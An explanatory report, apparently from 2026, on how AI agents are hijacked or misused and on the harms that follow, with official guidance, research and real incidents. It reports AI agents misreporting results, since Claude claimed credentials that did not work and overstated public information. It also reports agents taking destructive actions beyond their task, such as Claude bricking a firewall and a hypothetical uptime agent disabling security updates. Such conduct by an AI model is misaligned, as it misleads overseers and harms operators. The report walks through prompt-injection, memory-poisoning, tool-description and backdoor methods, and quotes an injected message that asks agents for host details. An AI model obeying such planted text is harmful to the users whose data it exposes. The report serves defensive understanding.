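# Misuse and misappropriation of agentic AI: lost productivity, service disruption, privacy breaches and how these harms are assessed

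## What does it mean to misuse or misappropriate an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions through software tools. Businesses use agents to write software, deal with customers and do routine office work, and private users use them for everyday errands. To do this work, an agent needs access to accounts, tools and data that belong to someone. Anyone who controls the agent, with or without permission, can use these in any way the agent can.

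Misuse is harmful use of an agent by someone authorized to use it. Misappropriation is the use of an agent, its access rights or its computing power by someone with no right to them, and it can cause the same damage.

### The parts of an agent

As an example, an invented company has 40 support staff, 20,000 customer records and an agent that handles incoming support tickets. All its figures are assumptions.

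The agent is built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The model reads a ticket and chooses the next step, usually a call to a tool, which is software the agent can use to act or to fetch data. This company's agent has a database search, an email sender and a form for updating tickets. The tool's result is added to the text the model reads, and the model chooses another step. The agent also draws on data sources (the tickets, the customer records and some help pages) and a memory that keeps notes from one step to the next. Permissions determine what the tools will do when the model calls them. Here the agent's account can read all 20,000 customer records, although each ticket concerns only one customer.

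*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes an AI agent in much the same way, as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives it tools. "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's current term for AI.

A manipulated agent is worse than a manipulated chatbot because it can use tools. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV telling the model to approve it. If the model can only answer, the score will be wrong, but the recruiter may still catch it. If the model can also send email, it may have sent an interview invitation before anyone looks. David C advises assessing the worst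 case by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

The candidate used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model will read and follow. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive through a web page, email, document or tool result, so the attacker doesn't need an account on the system. Prompt injection works because a language model receives both instructions and data as text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts the next piece of text from all of it. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by formally separating instructions from data. David C thinks there may never be an equivalent fix for language models.

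### The guidance of May 2026

The phrase "misused or misappropriated" comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The directorate's cyber security centre wrote this guide with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They published it on 1 May 2026, according to the New Zealand centre's page for the guide, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026). The introduction lists productivity losses, service disruption, privacy breaches and cyber security incidents as results of misuse or misappropriation.

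The agencies don't define "misuse," "misappropriate" or any of the four harms. They focus on weaknesses, which they sort into five groups, each with a short scenario.

Privilege risks arise when agents have more access than they need. In the agencies' scenario, a procurement agent has broad rights over financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains those rights, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because they show a trusted agent taking every action.

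Design and configuration risks arise when the system is built. In a scenario similar to that of the invented company, an agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account information, and the organisation has added an outside scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its access. The system relies on stored permission decisions. Once an attacker has compromised the component, the agent can keep calling sensitive account functions that should require a new check each time, and the attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

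Behaviour risks arise when agents act in unintended ways, with or without an attacker's involvement. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require reboots. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. A small flaw can cause several agents to pass the same vague subtasks back and forth until the traffic strains the whole system. Accountability risks arise when it is hard to establish which agent caused a harm, for example if planning, retrieval and execution agents all contributed to a wrong payment and the logs are fragmented.

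These are groups of causes, and the four harms are results. The agencies do not match the causes to the harms, and there is no neat way to do it, because an over-privileged agent, for example, can produce any of the four.

The agencies' main advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. For some repetitive work, they suggest considering whether the process needs to exist at all. The UK centre's presentation was more positive. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes it as "encouraging responsible, thoughtful, and scalable adoption", starting small. In August, the centre issued interim advice after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports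 that it told organisations to work out how much autonomy a system needs, and to give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials. Formal guidance is to follow.

The invented company already breaches the May standard, since 20,000 customer records are hard to describe as non-sensitive. The ticket agent in the agencies' own scenario arguably breaches it too. The agencies presumably expect many organisations to go further than the advice allows, and wrote the long lists of controls in the rest of the guide for those organisations.

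### Who does it, and who bears the harm

Other sources use the terms more loosely. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) groups everything under "misuse", which it divides into malicious actors deploying their own agents and malicious actors hijacking other people's. This is a reasonable starting point, but it has no obvious place for an employee who misuses an agent through a valid login. It helps to separate four cases, because they harm different people.

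In **misuse by the operator**, the agent does what its owner wants and outsiders suffer. On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", toolkits such as PentAGI and HexStrike that attackers use to run intrusions. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that CISA found no change in the attackers' techniques or in the weaknesses they target. Attackers can now work faster and at larger scale, and so reach more organisations. The victims have no say over the agent's permissions and may never learn that an agent was involved.

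**Misuse by an authorised user** usually harms the operator and anyone whose data the operator keeps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a malicious insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has the necessary permissions, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. In a milder case, Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost its operator more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the episode to show how easily users can exploit an agent's decisions, though whether it counts as misuse is partly a matter of judgement.

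Takeover is misappropriation in which an outsider steers what the agent does. In an example from the same article, attackers hid instructions in a website that led Google's Antigravity agent to steal user credentials and code. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the attacker as controlling the content but not directly controlling the agent. Takeover harms both the operator and the people whose data the agent can reach. In the support case, those people are customers, who did not choose to have an agent.

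**Theft of credentials or computing power.** Agents prove who they are to other software with secret keys or tokens. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) is right to list the theft of these separately from the manipulation of an agent, because a thief with a valid token can bypass the agent and any caution the developer trained into its model. Stolen credentials can also expose customers. A thief who steals computing power runs jobs on the operator's account, and the operator gets the bill.

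Some cases are hard to classify. Someone who logs in with an employee's stolen password has no right to use the agent, so this is misappropriation, but the logs will show what looks like an employee's ordinary work. Agents can also cause harm without anyone directing them. NIST, NSA and CISA call this a "control incident" when an agent's significant uninstructed actions compromise its operator's limits. They count the effects of prompt injection as instructed, so an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a ticket belongs under takeover.

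### The confused deputy and least privilege

The firewall logs and the poisoned ticket involve different culprits but the same fault, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its own rights on behalf of a person who lacks them. Norm Hardy wrote about the problem in a 1988 paper, which work on agents such as *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) still cites. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the problem by four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy holds it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result.

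The classic confused deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. It had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory, which also held a billing file. A user gave the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file, which the user could not have changed directly.

An ordinary question can cause the same failure. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work and runs the query. Preventing this requires checking what the employee is allowed to see, because a login check would only confirm their identity, which is genuine.

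According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), agents make the old problem harder in three ways. Their decisions are probabilistic and depend on the wording of their input. Authority passes through several people, programs and services. And the hostile request is embedded in an email or document, whereas a conventional program would receive an explicit command.

The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access that its task needs. David C relays a version from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. Under this rule, the support agent could open only a customer's own record while reading that customer's ticket. A poisoned ticket could still do damage, but the agent couldn't open the other 19,999 records.

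### Four harms, three properties

Security specialists describe damage to systems and data in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see the data. Integrity means data and systems stay correct, with no unauthorised changes. Availability means they work when people need them. The agencies did not define their four harms, so working definitions have to come from ordinary usage. The three properties help show how the harms relate.

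| Harm | Working definition | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity loss | Working time and paid resources that go to waste because someone misused or took over an agent, or because its operator withdrew it | None directly; often follows a loss of integrity or availability |
| Service disruption | A period in which a service is unavailable or too degraded for its users | Availability |
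| Privacy breach | Disclosure, alteration or loss of personal data, or access to it, without authority | Confidentiality above all, but also integrity and availability |
| Cyber security incident | An event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data | Any of the three |

Official definitions of an incident are less clear-cut than the table, and they disagree. Under US law, as quoted by NIST, NSA and CISA, an incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises one of the three properties without lawful authority, or that violates security or acceptable-use policies. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for cyber security incidents* (2026) instead require an unwanted or unexpected security event that has compromised business operations or has a significant probability of doing so. The employee with the salary question would probably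 have caused an incident under the US definition if company policy forbids the query, but this is doubtful under the Australian one because business carries on as before.

A privacy breach can include an organisation being unable to access personal information, even temporarily, according to *Breach notifications*, an information sheet from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner. The law firm Bell Gully calls this an availability breach and gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic and knocks it offline. In New Zealand, then, an attack that locks a company out of its customer records is both a service disruption and a privacy breach.

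The fourth harm differs from the other three because it often causes them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, makes a related distinction between enablers, such as gaining extra privileges or lasting access, and harmful outcomes. The other three harms can also occur without the fourth. For example, an employee who runs up a large bill by using the company's agent for a private business wastes money without compromising any system or data, though the policy clause in the American definition might still cover this.

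Suppose an attacker uses a message in one ticket to take over the invented company's agent, and the agent emails customer records to a stranger. This is a cyber security incident, because the records are no longer confidential, and a privacy breach for every customer whose record was sent. The company then switches the agent off while it investigates. Customers wait longer for answers, and if the wait is long enough, the service is effectively down. The 40 support staff go back to sorting tickets by hand and checking what the agent did. The attacker directly caused the security incident and the privacy breach, while the disruption and lost working time came from the company's sensible response.

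## How does an attacker take over someone else's agent?

The attacker who sent the poisoned support ticket needed no password and didn't have to break any software, because anyone can write to customer support and the agent reads whatever arrives. Other takeovers start from a web page, a tool, a saved note or another agent, but they tend to follow the same course. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 papers, security advisories and incident reports published up to July 2026 and divided that course into six stages.

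### From planted text to harm

At *insertion*, the attacker puts malicious or misleading material where an agent may find it, in this case in a ticket. *Exposure* happens when the agent opens the ticket. The attacker can count on this because the company built its agent to read every ticket, whereas someone who plants instructions on a web page has to wait for an agent to visit. At *interpretation*, the model treats the planted text as an instruction, evidence or a sign of authority. For instance, it might treat a line in the ticket as if the company's administrators had written it.

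The damage usually starts at the *action* stage, when the agent searches the customer database and emails the results to a stranger. *Persistence or spread* follows if the agent saves a note that affects later tickets, or passes the instructions to another agent. In the last stage, *detection and recovery*, the company has to notice the takeover, stop it and remove whatever it left behind.

Not every attack needs all of these. The ticket attacker could take the records in one pass and never touch the agent's memory.

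The first four stages can happen within seconds of each other or weeks apart. Of the 57 prompt injection attacks in the review, 52 take effect as soon as the agent processes the planted text. But of the 34 attacks on an agent's memory or document store, 31 take effect only when the agent retrieves the planted item, which may be during a different task for a different user.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and three American universities, among others, describes a real flaw of this sort in ChatGPT's Mac app. An attacker could use a document or website to plant instructions in the app's memory feature, which normally holds the user's preferences. The app would then send all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

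The delay makes such attacks hard to catch. Suppose a ticket in March leads the support agent to save a note that an outside email address belongs to the company's auditors. In June an employee asks the agent to send the auditors a list of customers, and the agent looks up the address and sends the list there. The June request is genuine, and nothing in the June tickets is suspicious. An inspector who examined the March ticket at the time would have seen a false statement but no harm. The company can trace the leak back to that ticket only if the agent kept a record of where the note came from.

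Tools can cause a similar delay if they are harmless when inspected and change afterwards. *SoK* compares how long footholds last. Text injected into a conversation generally lasts for that session. A poisoned document lasts as long as the index that contains it, and an attacker inside a supplier can get back in through the supplier's updates.

### The main routes

Truong-Le and colleagues counted 284 distinct attacks. They put each in one of eight classes, according to the mechanism that makes it work.

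| Class | How it works | Attacks | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and actions | Manipulated tool descriptions or interfaces steer which tools the agent calls, and how | 70 | 21 |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | Planted text in content the agent reads redirects what it does | 57 | 38 |
| Skills and supply chain | A malicious add-on, package or dependency carries the attack in | 51 | 17 |
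| Memory and document stores | Planted entries influence the agent when it retrieves them | 34 | 21 |
| Computer-use and coding agents | The attack exploits an agent's ability to run commands, edit files or control a browser | 24 | 10 |
| Backdoors | Harmful behaviour stays dormant until a trigger appears | 19 | 14 |
| Multi-agent | One agent's compromised output becomes another agent's input | 18 | 12 |
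| Goals and planning | Steps that each look valid add up to a malicious result | 11 | 4 |

One source can describe attacks in several classes, so the last column adds up to more than 98.

Truong-Le and colleagues warn that these counts reflect what the literature covers, not how common or severe the attacks are in practice. A single paper can contribute several attacks, and the list mixes real-world incidents with laboratory demonstrations and theoretical proposals. Even the total depends heavily on judgement. Two people went through the sources independently and recorded 280 and 251 attacks, but only 164 of the records matched. The team resolved the rest afterwards. The two reviewers had chosen the same class for 79% of the matching records, so the classes seem more reliable than the total of 284.

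**Content the agent reads.** Planted text can come from the maker of a tool the developer already uses. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer who was running ordinary cloud queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries began to return errors containing a long message in English addressed to an AI agent. The message requested the computer's login name and public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions.

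The developer sent nothing, and there is no sign that any agent complied. Alibaba Cloud described the text as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would no longer return such measures as prompts. The purpose may well have been defensive, but the method was indirect prompt injection. The developer had checked that the responses came over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain, but a certificate can't show whether an agent should obey a message, only who sent it.

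*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for use against agents.

Coding agents are especially exposed because they read other people's files and can run commands. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which instructions hidden in a code file led Anthropic's Claude Code to read secret keys and send them off the developer's computer. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but Anthropic had mistakenly exempted the one the attack used.

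**Misleading tool descriptions.** An agent chooses among its tools by reading a short description of each. Many agents get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Whoever writes a description can therefore influence the agent before it runs any of the tool's code. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommend a standard format that avoids persuasive language. A description can also contain instructions, which the model may treat as requirements for using the tool. A scanner that looks for malicious code will miss the attack because it is written in ordinary prose.

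**Poisoned memory and document stores.** Many agents search a collection of documents and add the most relevant passages to the model's input. An attacker who can add to the collection can write a passage that matches a likely question, so that the agent retrieves it when someone asks. *SoK* cites research in which a few planted documents were enough to steer a system's answers. The support company's weak points would be the agent's own notes and any help pages that outsiders can suggest edits to.

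**Malicious add-ons and packages.** Developers extend agents with ordinary software packages and with "skills", which are bundles of written instructions and scripts for particular tasks. The six agencies warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate name or one very like it. A skill file may look like documentation while the harmful part is in a secondary file or on a remote server. A digital signature confirms who published the add-on but not how it behaves.

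An add-on can also attack an agent from the outside. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by the firm Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent had nine built-in tasks that started when the user clicked, but it did not check that the click was real. Any other extension in the same browser could fake a click and make the agent read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attack exploited an ordinary software flaw and did not require planting text for the model to misread. The flaw was serious because of what the agent could access.

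**Hidden triggers.** An attacker who can influence how a model is trained may be able to build harmful behaviour into it. In the BadAgent attack, researchers further trained a model so that a particular trigger would set off actions the attacker chose, including unsafe use of tools. Attackers can also hide triggers in skills, workflows and tools. Tests that don't include the trigger will miss the harmful behaviour.

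**Messages between agents.** When several agents share a job, one agent's output becomes another's input, and the second agent may have much greater access than the first. An attacker can take over the first agent and use it to reach the second. Some attacks split a harmful instruction across messages that are each harmless, so checking messages one at a time doesn't help. Attacks between agents can also cross from one organisation to another.

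**Stealing keys and tokens** has no class of its own in the review, which concentrates on attacks that affect an agent's behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that keys are easiest to steal when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly. Detection tools may miss the theft because the thief acts under an identity that they already classify as normal. One route can also lead to another. The Claude Code attack began with planted text and ended with stolen keys, which the thief could then use without Claude Code.

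### Why planted text works

All attacks that rely on planted text exploit the lack of a boundary between instructions and data. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that the architecture of current agents generally requires combining both in a single input.

Developers use special markers to label which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and train the model to give these sources different levels of authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model represents these labels internally. They put identical passages of web text under different labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of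 the label.

They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening that included some of the model's own reasoning. On average, the classifier gave the reasoning text an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when the researchers removed all the labels, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's words. The labels made almost no difference because the classifier's output depended on the style of the text.

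Ye and colleagues found similar results for other sources of text. A model can treat a command on a web page as if it came from the user because it sounds like something a user would write. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion about sources was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may keep track of sources better.

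Better training might reduce this confusion, but Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that it can't remove it. They start from the modest requirement that when a model decides whether to call a tool, write to memory or refuse a request, the meaning of outside text may affect the decision, but irrelevant details of its encoding may not. For example, adding a string of meaningless characters to a ticket should never change whether the agent sends an email. They prove that no defence working entirely inside the model's shared processing can guarantee this.

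Their proof has three parts. The first concerns the chance of working out, from the model's internal representation of some text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, even the best possible method has an error rate of

½ × (1 − *D*),

where *D* measures how far the two sets of representations differ. *D* is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. At *D* = 0.9, the best method is still wrong 5% of the time, and only complete separation brings the error to zero. The second part shows that the model mixes untrusted text into the same calculations that produce its decisions. The third is that training covers a finite number of examples, while there are endless ways to encode the same content.

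How much this establishes depends on the overlap. At the model's input the overlap is certain, because the word "send" becomes the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume that there is also overlap in the deeper layers, where the model has taken the surrounding text into account. That assumption is plausible, and the gardening experiment supports it for the model tested, but much of the argument depends on it. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee, so a model that meets its conditions could still fail only very rarely.

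Pant and colleagues list designs that avoid the limit. A system could process trusted and untrusted text separately, or be built so that untrusted text never reaches the parts that make decisions. Alternatively, a conventional program outside the model could approve or block each tool call. This last option is the most practical for the support company, whose database could enforce the rule of one customer per ticket however persuasive the ticket is.

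*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the problem with one that operating systems addressed through data execution prevention, which keeps memory for data separate from memory for instructions. It notes that no equivalent is widely used for language models. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), separators, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering practices but don't create a hard security boundary.

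### Why filters miss rewordings

A filter on incoming text can easily block phrases used in earlier attacks, but David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can express the same request in endless ways and the model will understand most of them. The ability to understand unfamiliar wording makes a language model useful, but it also makes the model responsive to reworded attacks. Truong-Le and colleagues found that more sophisticated prompt guards also struggle when an attack is indirect or paraphrased, builds up over several messages, or depends on context.

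Models can have the same weakness as filters. Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might ignore a planted command. It may correctly identify the text as coming from a web page, in which case the wording does not matter. Or it may have learned in training to refuse similar attacks, in which case a new version can succeed. They think current defences rely mostly on the second, which would explain why models with nearly perfect scores on standard tests still fail against skilled human attackers.

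*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack repeated with small changes.

A developer also can't just tell the agent to ignore every instruction in outside material. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that people often give agents incomplete instructions and expect them to find the rest as they work, for example in a skill file. The support agent is an extreme case, because almost every ticket asks for something and the agent's job is to do it. The agent should carry out "Please send me a copy of my last invoice" but refuse "please send me everyone's invoices", because the customer is only entitled to see their own. A filter that looks for instructions will flag both requests, and one that looks for suspicious wording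 may pass both.

### The procurement scenario, step by step

The agencies' fictional procurement scenario shows how a takeover can depend on decisions an organisation made long before the attacker arrived. The organisation gives its procurement agent broad access to reduce friction, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them. Each choice probably saves time, and none causes harm by itself.

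Then an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow. The agencies don't say what the tool does, so suppose it converts currencies. The organisation classed it as low-risk, presumably because a currency converter can't do much on its own. But the agent reads the converter's output, and the agencies warn elsewhere in the guidance that tools can send arbitrary instructions back to the model. The organisation should have assessed the tool together with the agent, because the risk of connecting it includes anything the agent might do after reading that output.

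The agencies say that the attacker "inherits" the agent's privileges. In this version, the attacker uses the converter to send carefully written requests to the agent, which carries them out with its own access, as a confused deputy. The converter itself never receives a login to the payment system. Broad permissions made this possible. An agent with read-only access to contracts could not have altered one, whatever it was told.

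The guidance also recommends checking authorisation at every request. This would catch out-of-date permissions but might not catch this attack, because the procurement agent has the right to approve payments and will pass any check that looks only at its identity. The check also has to cover where the request came from and whether it fits the task.

The attacker now changes contracts and approves payments. Having one agent that can do both helps the attacker, because a payment that looks wrong under the old contract may look right under the altered one. The agencies advise separating such duties and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. The organisation in the scenario had done neither, or at least not in a way that stopped the payments. The other agents add to the problem because they accept whatever the procurement agent produces as sound.

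Finally, the audit logs look legitimate because they accurately record that the procurement agent changed the contract and approved the payment. The organisation had set up its logs to record which account took an action, which is usually enough when the account belongs to a person. For an agent, an investigator also needs to know what it had just read, so the guidance recommends logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. With such a log, an investigator could see that the approvals followed an odd response from a currency converter.

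### Are these attacks new in kind?

The six agencies think organisations should extend their existing cyber security frameworks to cover agents rather than set up a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems are IT systems, which run on the same hardware and networks and face many of the same threats. CAISI similarly calls agent hijacking the latest form of an "age-old" problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

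*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports this view by comparing eleven real attacks on agents with five established security principles, such as least privilege. Every attack broke at least one principle, and all eleven let information flow somewhere it should not have gone. The fake click in the Chrome extension is also a familiar problem in web development.

The research reviews put more emphasis on what has changed. *SoK* describes a "qualitatively different attack surface", because agents keep information between tasks, make decisions and act on other systems. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, stress that this creates a loop. Planted text can alter a decision, the decision can change a file or a database, and the agent can later read the changed file and make another bad decision. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Thinker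 to Society*, argue that existing frameworks fail to address agents' vulnerabilities, and that groups of agents create dangers that can't be deduced from the weaknesses of each member.

The two sides are closer than these statements suggest. The agencies concede that rules designed for people don't always carry over to agents, and that current catalogues of threats may miss attacks unique to agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* expresses confidence in old principles but admits that they fit agents awkwardly. The maker of a phone app can list the permissions the app needs in advance because it does a fixed set of things. An agent's needs change with every request, and somebody has to translate each informal request into precise permissions. Doing that reliably is still a research problem.

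Programmers could repair older confused deputies, but David C regards a language model as "inherently confusable", which seems to be what is really new. An organisation therefore has to design the rest of the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes be fooled. The methods for doing so are mostly old, which supports the agencies' position on who should be in charge of agent security. It would still be a serious mistake for a security team to treat prompt injection as just another bug to patch.

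Zhang and colleagues' claim about groups of agents is harder to judge. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that attacked agents experimentally and published their materials, and most of the evidence came from agents working alone.

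## How do people misuse agents they already have access to?

An attacker who runs their own agent chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides which tools it gets. An employee who misuses an employer's agent has less freedom, but that agent already has access to the employer's systems.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

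The group had written software that broke each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to separate copies of Claude. After a person entered a target, Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person then decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, tested which systems they opened, and sorted the stolen data by its likely intelligence value. People authorised the use of the credentials and made the final decision on which data to take.

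These approvals took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. To steal a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and timing of the requests. At their peak, requests came several times a second, too fast for a person to type. This is good evidence that people weren't directing each step, but weaker evidence of how much labour the agent saved, because Anthropic does not explain what counts as a unit of work and people had to build the software first.

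Claude also claimed to have credentials that turned out not to work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was describing the models of 2025.

### Card thefts in 2026

A year later, one operator was attacking far more organisations. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) summarises findings that the security firm Gambit published on 22 September 2026. The operator had been active since July. From 10 to 15 September, they started 105 attack projects and got into at least 27 companies, including a major US airline and a Fortune 500 hospitality company. All these figures come from Gambit, which worked them out from the logs and stolen data on the attacker's server and checked some of the break-ins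 on live websites.

The operator used three open-source agents. Strix scanned websites for weaknesses, Cairn carried out attacks from start to finish, and Hermes ran the campaign and attacked some targets itself. Hermes used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the other two used models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek. The operator typed 1,951 prompts in 260 sessions, an average of 7.5 per session. Gambit says this came to only a few prompts per target.

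The attacker installed skimmers on many of the sites to copy card details as customers entered them. Gambit confirmed skimmers at 19 of the victims it named and found them on more than 100 other websites. At one wine retailer, a scheduled task reinstalled the skimmer every two minutes after the company had redeployed its site. But all of the roughly 600,000 card records came from two companies, so the size of the theft depended more on those companies than on the number of break-ins.

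The widely reported price of $25 is the average cost of a completed scan, which only looks for a way in. Gambit put the cost of the whole campaign at $12,000 to $18,000, which is less than $700 per victim even if the 27 companies were the only ones.

Two months later the firm SOCRadar found another server containing logs from Strix and Cairn. According to SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026), the operator had breached three payment processors and stolen 737,793 card numbers. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) adds that the operator had aimed Strix at 26 payment and affiliate providers between 17 and 25 November. Just over half the cards were still valid, and about a quarter came with their security codes. SOCRadar has only medium confidence that Cairn's agents extracted the data.

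### The breach notified in Spain

On 14 September 2026 Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach carried out by an AI agent. Organisations must by law report such breaches, and the one that reported this breach had apparently recognised that an agent was involved. *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) and *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) both quote the post by the agency's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes.

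The agent ran on what he called a "known language model". It scanned generic files for weaknesses, logged in, and searched the application on its own until it found a flaw, which it used to change personal data and access invoices.

Neither account identifies the organisation or the model, or gives the number of people affected. Pérez Bes cautioned that all the information came from the organisation's own notification, needed further analysis and could not establish a statistical trend. It is also uncertain whether a person directed the attack. Muncaster infers that one did from the agency's description of the agent as an "instrument" for chaining the phases together. That is a sensible reading, especially as the agency could have said that the agent acted against its operator's wishes and did not.

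"First" here means the first case that a victim recognised and reported to the agency. Victims mostly see logins and requests, and need some reason to think an agent was behind them, so there may well have been earlier cases that looked like ordinary hacking.

### What an agent changes for an attacker

The clearest changes are in speed and the number of targets. When the September operator's agents broke in, they usually did so in less than a day, and often in a few hours. The agents in the espionage campaign kept separate records for each target and could resume work days later without a person having to work out where they had stopped. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned on 27 May that attackers were using AI to develop attacks faster and deploy them at scale. A scan costs $25, so a small company may be worth an attacker's time and can no longer assume it will be ignored.

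It is harder to say how much less skill an attacker needs. Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups may now be able to run large attacks, but its own case is poor evidence for this because the group was well resourced and professionally coordinated. The card theft is better evidence, because a single operator using freely available agents got into 27 companies in under a week. Still, somebody had equipped Hermes with 121 skills, 78 of them for attacks, and Gambit doesn't know who the operator was or what they could have done unaided.

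The methods have changed much less. The espionage group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and ThreatRoundup describes the November operator's entry methods as "nothing exotic". *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado* (Vázquez Paredes, 2026) reports that the Spanish data protection agency, like CISA, sees known techniques working faster, adapting better and reaching more targets, rather than new threats. If that is right, familiar precautions such as fixing known flaws and limiting access should still work, provided defenders apply them sooner.

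Agents can also spoil an attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes an attack on an Australian utility in which the attacker had Claude try to change a firewall's settings. When its commands failed, Claude downloaded the firewall's configuration, edited it and uploaded it again, after which nobody could reach the firewall. An attacker trying to stay hidden would be unlikely to choose that. Other agents left labels and descriptions in victims' systems that could have exposed the attack.

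A person still has to choose the targets, pay for servers and turn stolen data into money. SOCRadar had not seen the November cards on sale, although the thief had arranged them in the format that card-fraud shops use.

### The insider and the firewall logs

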